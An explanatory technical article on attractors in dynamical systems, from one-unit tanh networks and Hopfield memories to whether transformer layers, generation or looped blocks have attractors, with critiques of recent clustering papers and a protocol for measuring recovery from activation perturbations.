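# Attractors in neural network activations: measuring their geometry and the recovery from perturbation

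## What an attractor is

An attractor is a set of states that a system settles into and returns to when something disturbs it. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom, and a nudge only delays this. The idea comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time under a given rule. Neuroscientists use it to explain how a brain circuit can hold a memory steady, and researchers now look for attractors inside trained artificial neural networks. The internal states of these networks are lists of numbers, which a computer can record and alter before running the network forward again. If a network has attractors, some changes to those numbers will fade within a few steps and others will move the network to a different attractor.

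Scheinerman (1996), in *Invitation to Dynamical Systems*, defines a dynamical system as a state vector, which describes the condition of the system exactly, and a function, or update rule, that turns the current state into the next one. His example is a ball thrown straight up, whose state is its height and velocity. Height alone does not determine what happens next, because a ball two metres above the ground may be rising or falling. The state must include everything the next step depends on, apart from any outside input. The sequence of states that the update rule produces from a given start is called a trajectory.

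### A network with one unit

The smallest useful example is a single unit that receives its own output as input, multiplied by a weight of 2:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t))

The state is a single number, x. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A trajectory that starts at 0.1 goes through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936 and 0.954, then levels off near 0.957. A trajectory that starts at −0.1 goes through the same numbers with a minus sign.

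A fixed point is a state that the update rule maps to itself. This network has three fixed points, at 0, about 0.957 and about −0.957. Without a disturbance, the network would stay at any of them forever, but after a small disturbance it returns only if it started at one of the outer two. This depends on the slope of the update rule at the fixed point, which is the factor by which one step multiplies a small disturbance. According to Math Insight's *The stability of equilibria for discrete dynamical systems*, a fixed point is stable if the absolute value of the slope is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

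At a fixed point of this network, the slope is 2(1 − x²). At zero the slope is 2, so a disturbance of 0.001 grows to 0.002, then 0.004, and the state moves away. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to roughly 0.017 in one step and to about 0.003 in the next. The estimate is a little off for a disturbance this large because the curve bends. At +0.957, a state pushed down by 0.1 lands 0.020 below the fixed point after one step, and a state pushed up by 0.1 lands 0.014 above it.

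A slope of exactly 1 does not determine whether a fixed point is an attractor. Reducing the weight from 2 to 1 changes the rule to tanh(x), which has slope 1 at zero, and nearby states still move slowly toward zero. The rule x + x³ also has slope 1 at zero, but nearby states move slowly away from zero.

### The Jacobian and its eigenvalues

A network with many units has a slope for each pair of units, and the Jacobian is the matrix of these slopes. The entry in row i and column j is how much the next value of unit i changes per small change in the current value of unit j. ChaosBook, an online textbook on chaos, describes the matrix geometrically, as the deformation of a tiny neighbourhood of states. The update turns a small ball of states around the fixed point into an ellipsoid by stretching it in some directions and squeezing it in others.

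Along some directions, the update stretches or shrinks a disturbance without turning it. These directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the stretching factors are its eigenvalues. A complex eigenvalue describes a disturbance that rotates as it grows or shrinks, and its size, or modulus, is the growth factor. As in the one-unit network, if every eigenvalue at a fixed point is below 1 in size, all small disturbances die out. If any eigenvalue exceeds 1 in size, a disturbance with any component along its direction grows. When the largest is exactly 1 in size, the Jacobian alone is not enough to determine whether a nonlinear network is stable. For a linear network, the University of Trieste's lecture slides *Systems Dynamics* show that an unrepeated eigenvalue of size 1 leaves a disturbance that neither grows nor fades, while a repeated one can make the system unstable.

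The eigenvalues determine how a small disturbance behaves in the long run, which may differ a good deal from its behavior in the first few steps. Suppose two units follow a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + 4b(t) and b(t+1) = 0.5b(t). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the fixed point at zero is stable. But a disturbance of 1 in b produces a value of 4 in a after one step, still 4 after two, then 3, 2 and 1.25, and a doesn't fall below 1 until the sixth step. An experimenter who stopped after two steps would record a disturbance that had quadrupled, even though the fixed point is stable. Away from fixed points, the Jacobian changes along the trajectory, so Lyapunov exponents, which average the stretching over many steps, replace eigenvalues.

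### The definition, clause by clause

An attractor need not be a single point, so it is defined more generally as a set. In *Strange attractors and Lyapunov dimension*, Gustafsson (2018) requires this set to be invariant, attracting and minimal. In the one-unit network, some sets are not attracting and some are not minimal.

An attractor must be *invariant*, meaning that a trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) also require the update rule to map the set exactly onto itself. Under the rule x/2, every trajectory that starts in the interval from −1 to 1 stays there, but the interval shrinks to half its length at each step. It therefore meets Gustafsson's condition but not the stricter one.

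An attractor must attract a neighbourhood, meaning that every state close enough to the set approaches it over time. Zero is invariant in the one-unit network but fails this condition, because nearby states move away from it. The notes add another condition, Lyapunov stability, which requires states that start near the set to stay near it as they approach. Attraction alone does not guarantee this. The notes give a rule on a circle under which every trajectory ends at one point, but a state just past that point travels all the way round before it arrives.

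*An attractor contains no smaller attractor.* In the one-unit network, the interval from −0.957 to 0.957 and the pair of its endpoints are both invariant, and both attract everything around them. Neither set counts as an attractor, because each endpoint meets the first two clauses on its own. Without this clause, a region enclosing any collection of attractors could count as a single large attractor.

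Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, condense the definition of an attractor to the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. None of these definitions involves a force. A footnote in *Attraction and Repulsion* mentions evolutionary biologists who objected to the word "attractor" because they thought it implied some agency that pulls trajectories in, but the word only describes where typical trajectories go.

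Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, thought the definitions then in use excluded too much, so he dropped the neighbourhood and stability requirements. His attractor is a closed set with two properties. First, the states whose trajectories converge to it have positive measure, so a starting state picked at random has a nonzero chance of being among them. Second, no smaller closed set attracts the same states, give or take a set of measure zero. Under this definition, every smooth system on a compact space (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges) has at least one attractor.

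Milnor's looser 1985 definition admits attractors that fail stricter definitions, and these cases matter when studying how a system responds to perturbation. One of his examples is the rule θ + 1 − cos θ on a circle, where zero is a fixed point and every other state moves forward until it approaches zero from behind. A state pushed backward from zero returns directly, but one pushed forward has to go round the whole circle first. Zero therefore attracts every state around it but is not Lyapunov stable. Another example is the quadratic rule x² − 1.401155…, for which almost every starting point leads to one fractal set. This set is Lyapunov stable, but it does not attract a whole neighbourhood, because exceptional starting points that never converge to it lie arbitrarily close to every point of the set.

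Milnor also warns that when a small change to the update rule destroys an attractor, it can leave behind a region where trajectories linger for many steps before they escape. If the escape takes long enough, it may be hard to tell such a region from an attractor in an experiment of finite length.

### Basins

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the system ends up at that attractor. In the one-unit network, every positive number lies in the basin of 0.957 and every negative number in that of −0.957, and the unstable fixed point at zero separates them. The network recovers from a large disturbance only if the state stays within the basin, which cannot be determined from the slope at the fixed point. For example, the network recovers from a push of −0.9 from 0.957, which leaves the state at 0.057, but a push of −1.0 takes the state past zero and it settles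 at −0.957.

We can show that a region holds an attracting set without following trajectories forever. *Attraction and Repulsion* defines a trapping region as a closed and bounded set that the update rule maps into its own interior, and proves that such a region always contains an attracting set. For the one-unit network, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is a trapping region because a single step maps it to the interval from 0.76 to 0.995. A trapping region remains one under small changes to the rule, so the attracting set inside cannot vanish or suddenly become much larger, though it may shrink.

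### Points, cycles, lines, rings and chaos

Attractors differ in shape and in how states move on them, and both affect what recovery from a perturbation looks like.

A **point attractor** is a stable fixed point. A disturbed state comes back to exactly where it was.

A **cycle** is a closed loop of states that the system visits in turn. Reversing the sign of the weight in the one-unit network, to tanh(−2x), produces a cycle of two states. The value alternates between 0.957 and −0.957, and nearby trajectories converge to the same cycle. On a cycle with many states, a disturbed trajectory may return to the loop but run ahead of or behind the undisturbed one.

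**Line and ring attractors** are continuous sets of fixed points. Consider two units, one that keeps its value, a(t+1) = a(t), and one that halves it, b(t+1) = 0.5b(t). The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. A disturbance in b dies out while one in a persists, so the network can store a continuous quantity. Khona and Fiete point out that the feedback in a line attractor has to cancel the natural decay of activity precisely. If the factor for a is 0.99 instead of 1, about 63 per cent of the stored value is lost after a hundred steps. Researchers have found approximate line attractors in trained networks. In Khona and Fiete's ring networks, neurons with a suitably symmetric pattern of connections produce a bump of activity that can rest anywhere around a circle. No single position of the bump is an attractor, because a bump moved to a neighbouring position stays there. The whole ring counts as one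 attractor under the three clauses, though under Milnor's conditions any arc of it would qualify too.

A **chaotic attractor** draws in nearby states from outside, while trajectories on it separate from each other. Milnor gives an example on a cylinder in which each step doubles the angle and halves the height, so the attractor is the circle at height zero. After eight steps, a state that started at height 0.5 is within 0.002 of the circle, but two states whose angles started a thousandth of a turn apart are now about a quarter of a turn apart. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare similarly say that small differences in starting state lead to large differences later, still on the attractor. A disturbed state can therefore return to a chaotic attractor without ever returning to the trajectory it would have followed. "Strange attractor" usually refers to a fractal shape, but Milnor stresses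 that shape and chaos are independent. Motion on the cylinder's attractor is chaotic even though the attractor is a plain circle, and the quadratic rule above has orderly, almost periodic motion on a fractal set.

Because real systems are noisy, their states stay near an attractor rather than exactly on it. Khona and Fiete therefore list three signs of an attractor in recordings: the states gather in a lower-dimensional subset of the full space, they return to it after a perturbation, and the subset persists for a long time without input to hold the system there. The first sign alone is weak evidence, because inputs that vary in only a few ways can produce it in a system with no attractor of that shape.

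### Hopfield's memory network

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes the best-known network built to have attractors. Each unit is either on or off, and the connection weights store patterns. When the network starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, its units update until none of them changes, which recovers the pattern.

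A version with five units, each +1 or −1, can be worked out by hand. Let the stored pattern be p = (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1). The weight between two units is the product of their values in p, so units that agree have a weight of +1 and units that differ have a weight of −1. No unit connects to itself. Under Hopfield's rule, the network updates one unit at a time, in random order. It adds up the values of the other four units, each multiplied by the weight of its connection to the unit being updated. That unit becomes +1 if the sum is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if it is zero.

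Suppose we flip the second unit from −1 to +1. The other four are still correct, and their weighted sum at the second unit is −1 −1 −1 −1 = −4, so one update restores it to −1. Meanwhile, each correct unit receives three contributions in favour of its present value and one against, so it does not change.

When four units are flipped and only the first is still correct, the four wrong units contribute −4 to the first, which flips to −1. The network then settles at (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1), the mirror image of the pattern. Hopfield noted that whenever a pattern is stable, its mirror image is too, because the weights depend only on which units agree.

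Hopfield proved that the network must come to rest by means of an energy, a number computed from the whole state: minus one half of the sum, over all ordered pairs of units, of the weight times the two values. When the weights are symmetric, every change of a unit lowers the energy or leaves it equal, so the state moves downhill to a local minimum. For the five-unit network:

| Units flipped | Energy | Final state |
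|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | the pattern |
| 1 | −2 | the pattern |
| 2 | +2 | the pattern |
| 3 | +2 | the mirror image |
| 4 | −2 | the mirror image |
| 5 | −10 | the mirror image |

Each basin contains 16 of the 32 possible states. The Jacobian does not apply here because a unit with only two values has no slope.

Larger networks do not always settle into a stored memory. Hopfield simulated a network of 30 units with five stored patterns and started it from random states. About 85 per cent of the runs ended in a stored memory, 10 per cent in stable states of no obvious meaning, and 5 per cent close to a memory. When he started from a damaged memory, the network reached the nearest stored memory more than 90 per cent of the time if the two differed in no more than five units, but only 20 per cent of the time if they differed in twelve. Recall deteriorated badly once the number of patterns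 passed about 0.15 times the number of units. With random weights that were not symmetric, most runs still reached a stable state, but some fell into a short cycle or wandered chaotically within a small region. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the result from two-valued units to units with a continuous range of output, like the tanh unit above.

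### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions (only earlier ones in a model that generates text), and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In a standard transformer,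 each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes from layer to layer, whereas the one-unit network and Hopfield's apply the same rule at every step.

### Three meanings of "reconstruction"

Papers on attractors in networks use the word "reconstruction" for three different things. It can mean the return of a disturbed state, as when Hopfield's network turns a damaged pattern back into the stored one. "Recovery" is a less ambiguous name for this. In work on autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, usually through a narrower middle layer, the reconstruction is the output. In the analysis of measured signals, attractor reconstruction means rebuilding the shape of an attractor from recordings, often of a single quantity. One method is delay embedding, which combines readings from successive moments into one vector.

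Success in one sense implies little about success in the others. A network that copied its input unchanged would be a perfect autoencoder by the usual measure of error, but it would never recover from a perturbation, because it would copy the perturbation too, however many times one fed its output back in.

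## Which process inside a model could have an attractor

An attractor is a property of a process, so a claim that a model has one is incomplete without a definition of the state and the step that updates it. A language model takes part in several processes. Its layers transform vectors in sequence, the model generates output token by token, and a program may feed the finished output back in. The same model can have an attractor in one of these processes but not in another.

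| Process | State | One step | Same rule each time? | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network over time | hidden vector | one time step | yes, if the input is constant | unlimited |
| Layers of a transformer | residual stream at all positions | one layer | no | a few dozen |
| Token-by-token generation | the whole context | one new token | yes, but chance may enter | until the program stops |
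| Repeated block, or output fed back | the vector or text that goes round | one pass | yes, if other inputs are constant | unlimited |

### A recurrent network over time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Its weights stay fixed during a run, so if the input is also constant, the update rule never changes and the run can last as long as the experimenter likes. The network can then meet every condition in the definition of an attractor. The tanh unit in the previous section is a recurrent network with no input.

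Which attractors exist depends on the input. Adding a constant input u to that unit gives the rule tanh(2x + u), which has two attractors when u is between about −0.533 and 0.533. At u = 0.6 the lower one is gone. A state that starts at −0.957 rises slowly, turns positive at the twelfth step and settles near 0.989. It is still at −0.572 after eight steps, so someone who stopped there might conclude that the lower attractor had survived. When the input changes from step to step, the update rule changes too, and the network is a non-autonomous system.

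One can prove that a fixed rule has a point attractor by showing that repeated steps bring states together. *Pullback and forward attractors of contractive difference equations* (Huynh and Kalkan, 2022) uses a version of the contraction mapping principle that applies to T steps at a time. If T steps multiply the distance between any two states by at most some number ℓ below 1, the rule has exactly one fixed point and every trajectory approaches it. Because T can be larger than 1, the method can work even when a single step pushes some states apart. In the previous section's two-unit example, a disturbance quadrupled before it faded. One step of that rule can stretch distances 4.5 times, measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences, but six steps shrink them to at most 77 per cent of their original size.

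A rule that contracts everywhere has only one fixed point, so the principle cannot apply to the whole state space of a network with several attractors. It can still apply inside a closed region that the rule maps into itself. For example, tanh(2x) maps the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 into itself and shrinks distances there to at most 84 per cent of their original size, so it has one fixed point in that interval, at 0.957.

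### The layers of a transformer

Through attention, the vector at one position depends on the previous layer's vectors at other positions, so the state is the residual stream at all positions together. For a 100-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 4,096 numbers per position, the state has 409,600 numbers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treat depth in this model as time and split each of the 32 layers in two, which gives 64 steps. They acknowledge that transformers lack the inherent dynamics over time that recurrent networks have.

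Each part of the ordinary definition of an attractor fails when applied across a model's layers. Every layer has its own weights, so layer 11 will generally change a vector that layer 10 leaves unchanged, and no single set of states is likely to stay invariant through all the layers. When the rule changes from step to step, mathematicians use a separate set for each step and require each rule to map its set onto the next one. In a finite stack of layers, this requirement excludes nothing, because one can start with any set of states at the first layer and apply the layers in turn to get the remaining sets.

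Attraction is normally defined by what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity, but a model with 32 layers has only 32 steps. Requiring the attractor to be the smallest attracting set does not solve the problem. Suppose every layer multiplied all distances by 0.9. After 32 layers, any two states would be at 3.4 per cent of their original distance, so every trajectory would attract every other and none could be singled out as the attractor. In *Areas of attraction for nonautonomous differential equations on finite time intervals*, Giesl and Rasmussen study whole areas of attraction because attracting solutions over a finite time are not unique. According to *Nonautonomous finite-time dynamics*, the same problem arises in meteorology and oceanography, where researchers know the velocities of air or water only for a limited period.

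#### Contraction over finite time

Finite-time contraction is one substitute for an attractor that doesn't require taking time to infinity. A block of layers contracts on a region if it reduces the distance between any two states in that region to at most ℓ times its original value, for some fixed ℓ below 1. This definition compares trajectories with each other, and *Reduced-Order Nonlinear Observers via Contraction Analysis and Convex Optimization* (2020) notes that contraction analysis can therefore establish convergence without knowing a particular solution. That suits a transformer, which has no known resting state to measure from. Finite-time Lyapunov exponents give the corresponding rate along a single trajectory.

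Huynh and Kalkan bound the contraction over several steps by multiplying the largest stretching factor of each step. A product below 1 guarantees contraction, but the steps together may still contract when the product is above 1. For six steps of the two-unit example, the product is about 8,300, although the six steps together shrink distances. Successive layers may likewise stretch in directions that do not line up, so it is better to measure the whole block than to multiply each layer's largest stretching factor.

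Whether two states converge also depends on how distance is measured. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) allows the measure of distance to vary with the step and the state, but only between a positive lower bound and an upper bound. Without the lower bound, the measure could change so that a constant distance appeared to shrink toward zero. Over a few dozen layers some pair of bounds always exists, so an experimenter has to choose the measure in advance. The choice matters in practice for transformers because activations can grow in magnitude with depth, as Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama 3.1 8B. Two states can then stay the same distance apart while that distance shrinks as a fraction of their magnitude.

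#### Pullback attractors

The other substitute is a pullback attractor. Ordinary, or forward, attraction concerns runs that start at a fixed step and continue forever. Pullback attraction instead fixes the step at which the state is observed and moves the start further into the past. A pullback attractor consists of one closed and bounded set for each step, and each step's rule maps its set onto the next. For any step t and any bounded collection of starting states, runs that begin early enough must also arrive at step t arbitrarily close to the set for t.

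The rule x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), with an input that alternates between +1 and −1, has a pullback attractor that is a single point alternating between 2/3 and −2/3. A run that started at 100 twenty steps ago is now within 0.0001 of that point. The rule halves the difference between any two runs at every step, so the point is also a forward attractor.

Kloeden, Pötzsche and Rasmussen (2011) show that a pullback attractor need not be a forward attractor. In their example, the rule multiplies the state by one factor before time zero and by another from then on. If the factors are 0.5 and then 2, a run that starts from 1 at time −20 is below 0.00001 at time 3, and earlier starts bring it even closer to zero, so zero is the pullback attractor. But a disturbance of 0.001 at time zero grows to more than 1 in ten steps, so zero is not a forward attractor. *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) calls pullback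 attraction the natural generalisation to changing rules, and the lack of forward attraction the key drawback of the theory. Disturbing an activation and measuring the effect on later layers tests forward attraction.

A transformer does not have a pullback attractor in any useful sense. Huynh, Kloeden and Pötzsche (2022), in *Numerical Dynamics of Integrodifference Equations*, require the time axis to have no beginning for a pullback attractor and no end for a forward attractor. A transformer's layers, which play the role of time here, have both a beginning and an end. Going back from layer 20, for example, reaches the input after only twenty layers.

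Adding imaginary layers before the first one does not solve this. Suppose each imaginary layer halves the distance to some chosen vector v. Runs from the distant past then all arrive at v, and the pullback attractor inside the real model is the trajectory that starts at v. Since v could be any vector, this construction could make any trajectory the attractor.

### Token-by-token generation

During generation, the state is the whole context, which consists of the prompt and every token since. The vector at the last position is not the full state, because the next step also depends on all earlier positions. The weights stay the same from token to token, as in a recurrent network. But the context grows by one token at each step, so it never recurs and the process has no fixed point or cycle in the strict sense. An experimenter can still study a set of contexts, such as all those that end in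 a repeated phrase. The set is invariant if the context always stays in it after entering.

Some programs keep only the most recent n tokens. If such a program also always picks the most probable next token, each state determines the next. The number of possible states is finite, so every run must eventually enter a cycle, though this might take too long to observe. The cycle is an attractor only if contexts that differ from it in a few tokens also end up in it.

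How long a disturbance lasts also depends on where the experimenter applies it and whether the program running the model reuses earlier computations. Programs usually store vectors computed at earlier positions and reuse them, so a disturbance that alters these vectors remains part of the state. If the program instead recomputes everything from the text after each token, a temporary disturbance survives only if it changed a token. The model could then appear to recover fully after one step even though no layer reduced the disturbance.

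Most programs sample the next token from the model's probabilities, so two undisturbed runs from the same prompt can diverge. Divergence after a disturbance is therefore not by itself evidence of instability. To account for this, researchers can use the same sequence of random numbers in the disturbed and undisturbed runs, or compare the distributions of many runs of each kind. For randomly driven systems, *Attractors. Then and now* states that forward attraction can hold as convergence in measure, which means that the probability of being further than any given distance from the attractor falls to zero. This requires the random influences to be ergodic, which roughly means that one long run has the same statistics as many separate ones. A conversation that stops after a few hundred tokens may be too short to show its long-run behaviour.

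### A repeated block, or output fed back as input

An experimenter can also apply a block of layers repeatedly to its own output. The state is the vector, or set of vectors, passed from one application to the next, and each pass through the block is one step. The weights are the same on every pass and the run can continue indefinitely, so this process can meet every clause of the definition. If the block also receives the original prompt on each pass, the prompt must stay constant. Looped transformers have such a repeated block built in. They may be trained with only a few passes, but an experimenter can run the block for longer to see whether its state settles.

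Repeating a block from an ordinary transformer is a different process from the one the model normally performs. In normal use, a vector goes through layer 15 once and then through layer 16, which has different weights. If a vector settles after a hundred passes through layer 15, that result applies to the repeated process.

A program can also feed a model's whole output back to it as input, for example by asking it to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on. If the instruction stays the same and the program does not sample, the state is the text. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, cite an experiment in which repeated paraphrasing led to cycles of period two. Such a cycle could be an attractor among texts, but this would not imply that the layers bring activations closer together during any single run.

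### Clusters and attractors

Testing whether a region of activation space is an attractor requires moving a state away from it and checking whether the state returns. Researchers often mistakenly call a region an attractor because the activations from many related prompts lie close together there, which only shows where different inputs end up.

Clusters can exist without attraction, for example under a rule that doubles a number at each step. Suppose one group of numbers starts near 1 and another near 10, each with a spread of 0.001. After three steps the groups are near 8 and 80, each with a spread of 0.008. Each group is still narrow compared with the gap between them, but every disturbance has grown eightfold. Conversely, states on a ring attractor may be spread around the whole ring and form no compact cluster.

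Even a measured decrease in spread can be misleading, because many studies use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding (10, 10) to both reduces it to about 0.005 but leaves the ordinary distance between them unchanged. Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream, so a large component common to all prompts can have this effect.

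#### An average state for each concept

Chytas and Singh ran 28 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, seven for each of four fictional worlds, and found that the activations at layer 24 group by world even though the prompts share few words. Programming languages separate most clearly at layer 19 and books at layer 18. They also show clusters in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Their "attractor" for a concept is the average activation over all its sample prompts. They choose the layer where the distance between concept averages most exceeds the distance of individual prompts from their own average. This procedure returns an average and a best layer for any set of labelled prompts, whether or not the model has attractors. Even if the model has attractors, the average need not lie on one. In the one-unit network, the average of the two attractors at ±0.957 is zero, which is the unstable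 fixed point.

The paper explains the clusters with iterated function systems, which are finite collections of maps that each bring points closer together. If one applies all the maps to any closed and bounded set of points, combines the outputs and repeats, the result converges to a single set, often a fractal, that the collection maps onto itself. Chytas and Singh conjecture that a model's layers act this way and send related prompts toward a set for each concept.

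The theorem requires the same maps to be applied at every round, without end, but a model has a finite number of layers and each applies a different map. The theorem also gives only one attractor per system. If the layers contracted distances everywhere, activations for prompts about Python and prompts about Narnia would converge too. Separate attractors would require contraction within each concept's region and some expansion between regions, and clustering alone cannot establish that both occur.

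Chytas and Singh fit a separate map for each concept. The map multiplies activations by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, and applying it several times should turn the concept's activations at layer 0 into those at the chosen layer. They require the map to be contractive, so it has an attractor by construction. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so a close fit to a small set of prompts would be weak evidence that the layers themselves contract.

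An attractor must also be invariant, meaning that a trajectory that enters it stays there. After layer 24, the residual stream passes through eight more layers before the prediction, and the trajectory leaves the concept's region. The paper suggests that the region also keeps the model on topic from one token to the next. This claim is about generation, where the state is the context, so it needs separate evidence.

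The case for the word "attractor" rests largely on usefulness. If a concept's average stands for something the model computes with, adding or subtracting it should change the output predictably, and it does:

- **Toxic text.** The test asked for neutral rewrites of toxic sentences. Subtracting the average activation for toxic text at layer 16 reduced the toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7 in a comparison with Llama 2 7B as the baseline. A score for overlap with the reference text also fell, from 73.2 to 61.3.
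- **Code translation.** Adding the average for a target programming language at layer 19 made Llama 3.1 8B translate code into that language without an instruction to do so.
- **Blocking.** On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors whose details a model should withhold, comparing activations with stored averages blocked more than 90 per cent of the relevant questions at some thresholds, with little loss of general ability.

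These results show that the averages carry usable information about concepts. They do not require attractors, because a steering vector can work by moving the state in a direction that later layers use. In a model with attractors, small additions to the state should fade and larger ones should move it to another basin.

#### Paraphrases of an identity document

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) applies the idea of an attractor to an identity document, a text that tells an AI agent who it is, how it reasons and what it remembers. The original is a 609-word Russian document for an agent called YAR. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases by hand and compared all eight versions with seven documents for other agents, such as a legal advisor and a fitness coach. He ran each document through the model once, averaged the activations over all token positions and computed cosine distances between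 the averages.

| Model | Layer | Mean distance among the eight versions | Mean distance to other agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | 0.36 |

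The separation is large. At layers 8 and 24 of Llama, every pair of YAR versions is closer together than any pair of a YAR version and another agent's document. Vasilenko reports effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by a standard deviation) of about 1.8 to 1.9, which match the result of dividing by the standard deviation of all the distances. The usual formula, which uses the spread within each group, gives 3.7 to 4.8 from the same data. The reported p-values, as low as about 10⁻³⁷, are less reliable because the calculation assumes that 84 distances among 15 documents are independent. There are only 6,435 ways to divide 15 documents into groups of eight and seven, so a test that shuffled whole documents could not give a p-value below about 0.00016.

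Several controls support the finding that content matters. Three other documents with the same headings, commands and length as the original, but describing different agents, remained clearly separate from the YAR versions. A five-sentence summary of YAR was closer to the centre of the cluster than any of 30 random excerpts of similar length. In Llama, the summary's distance from the centre fell by 72 per cent between layers 8 and 24, from 0.248 to 0.069. The average excerpt's distance fell by only 38 per cent, from 0.583 to 0.359, although this was a larger absolute drop. The summary's proportional fall is the result that most suggests convergence, but it is as ambiguous as all cosine distances, and the summary still ended about ten times further from the centre than the paraphrases were from each other.

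Other results limit what can be concluded from the cluster. Paraphrases of a financial analyst's document also clustered, so the effect is not specific to YAR or to a persistent identity. The effect disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token's activation in Llama, where the distances at layer 8 were 0.234 among the YAR versions and 0.238 to other agents. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so this result is hard to reconcile with a state that holds the model in an identity. An average over positions is also not a state in the dynamical sense, because very different residual streams can have the same average and then lead to different averages.

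The distances among the paraphrases fall between layers 8 and 24, but relative to the distance from other agents they shrink only in Llama. In Gemma the ratio rises slightly. Vasilenko describes his claim as geometric rather than dynamical and says that a contractive mechanism remains an open question. His usual phrase, "attractor-like geometry", fairly describes a hypothesis. The measurements establish that these two models represent paraphrases of the same document similarly on average.

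#### A test for attraction

To find out whether such a cluster attracts, an experimenter has to move a state while keeping the prompt the same:

1. Run a prompt and record the residual stream at every position and layer.
2. Run it again, adding a small random vector at a layer before the cluster appears. Repeat this for many directions and several sizes.
3. At each later layer, measure how far the disturbed state is from the undisturbed one and from the states of other prompts in the cluster, using a ruler fixed in advance.
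4. Take two prompts of equal length from different clusters, start the later layers from mixtures of their states, and record where the mixtures go.

If the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states shrinks for disturbances in every direction, the layers contract around the undisturbed trajectory. If the disturbed state returns to the cluster but not to its old trajectory, the cluster may attract as a set, as a ring attractor does. Tests with mixtures of two concepts' states distinguish these cases from a general contraction unrelated to the concepts. If each concept has its own basin, most mixtures should end near one cluster or the other, with an abrupt switch between them as the mixing proportion changes.

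Neither study ran this test. Fernando and Guitchounts came closer. They moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to chosen points, followed it through the remaining layers, and described the recovery as "attractor-like". Even complete recovery would demonstrate only contraction over a finite number of layers. Showing an attractor in the full sense would require a process that can keep running, such as a recurrent network with constant input or a repeated block.

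## How to measure recovery after a perturbation

To measure recovery, an experimenter runs the same system twice, disturbs one run, and tracks the difference between their states. If the difference shrinks, the system is recovering. The result depends heavily on the measure used. Cosine similarity, which is popular for transformers, can rise almost to 1 even when no layer has corrected the disturbance. A stable system can also enlarge a disturbance many times over before it starts to recover.

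### The protocol

1. Run the system and record its undisturbed state h(k) at every step k.
2. Run it again without changing anything. Any difference between these two runs is noise, and the experiment cannot detect a disturbance smaller than that.
3. Choose the step and the part of the state to disturb, such as the vector at one token position after layer 10.
4. Choose a direction v, which is a vector of length 1, and a size ε. Add εv to the state.
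5. Continue the run with the same inputs and, if the process involves chance, the same random numbers. Record the disturbed state h′(k).
6. Compute the difference d(k) = h′(k) − h(k) at every later step.
7. Repeat with many directions, sizes and starting inputs.

The second step matters because noise can dominate the result. Language models often compute in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that combine the weight changes from two separate rounds of extra training, and estimated how much each layer contributed to an interaction between the two changes. When Zhu recomputed the estimates in 32-bit precision, they shrank to 14–23 per cent of their original values, so most of the original signal was rounding error. Zhu therefore ran the interventions in 32-bit precision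 and required repeated runs to give identical results, bit for bit.

The disturbance should be well above the noise but no larger than the differences that ordinary inputs produce. Zhu's disturbances were 1.5 to 14 per cent of the length of the state vector, and at most 0.6 times the spread of the model's states across prompts. Editing the text gives little control over the size of the disturbance, so Jaca, Török and Benedek (*Chaos in reason*, 2026) added random vectors of fixed length to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. If halving the size ε also halves every later difference, the disturbance is small enough for the Jacobian to describe its effect.

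Random directions give a fair sample, but they can miss a rare direction that the system amplifies. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only 1/64 along any given direction. Suppose a disturbance along one direction grows 19-fold over ten steps, while any disturbance perpendicular to it shrinks to 0.35 of its size. A random disturbance then shrinks to about 0.46 of its size, so researchers who tested only random directions would conclude that the system recovers. They should therefore also test the most amplified direction, which can be computed from the Jacobian.

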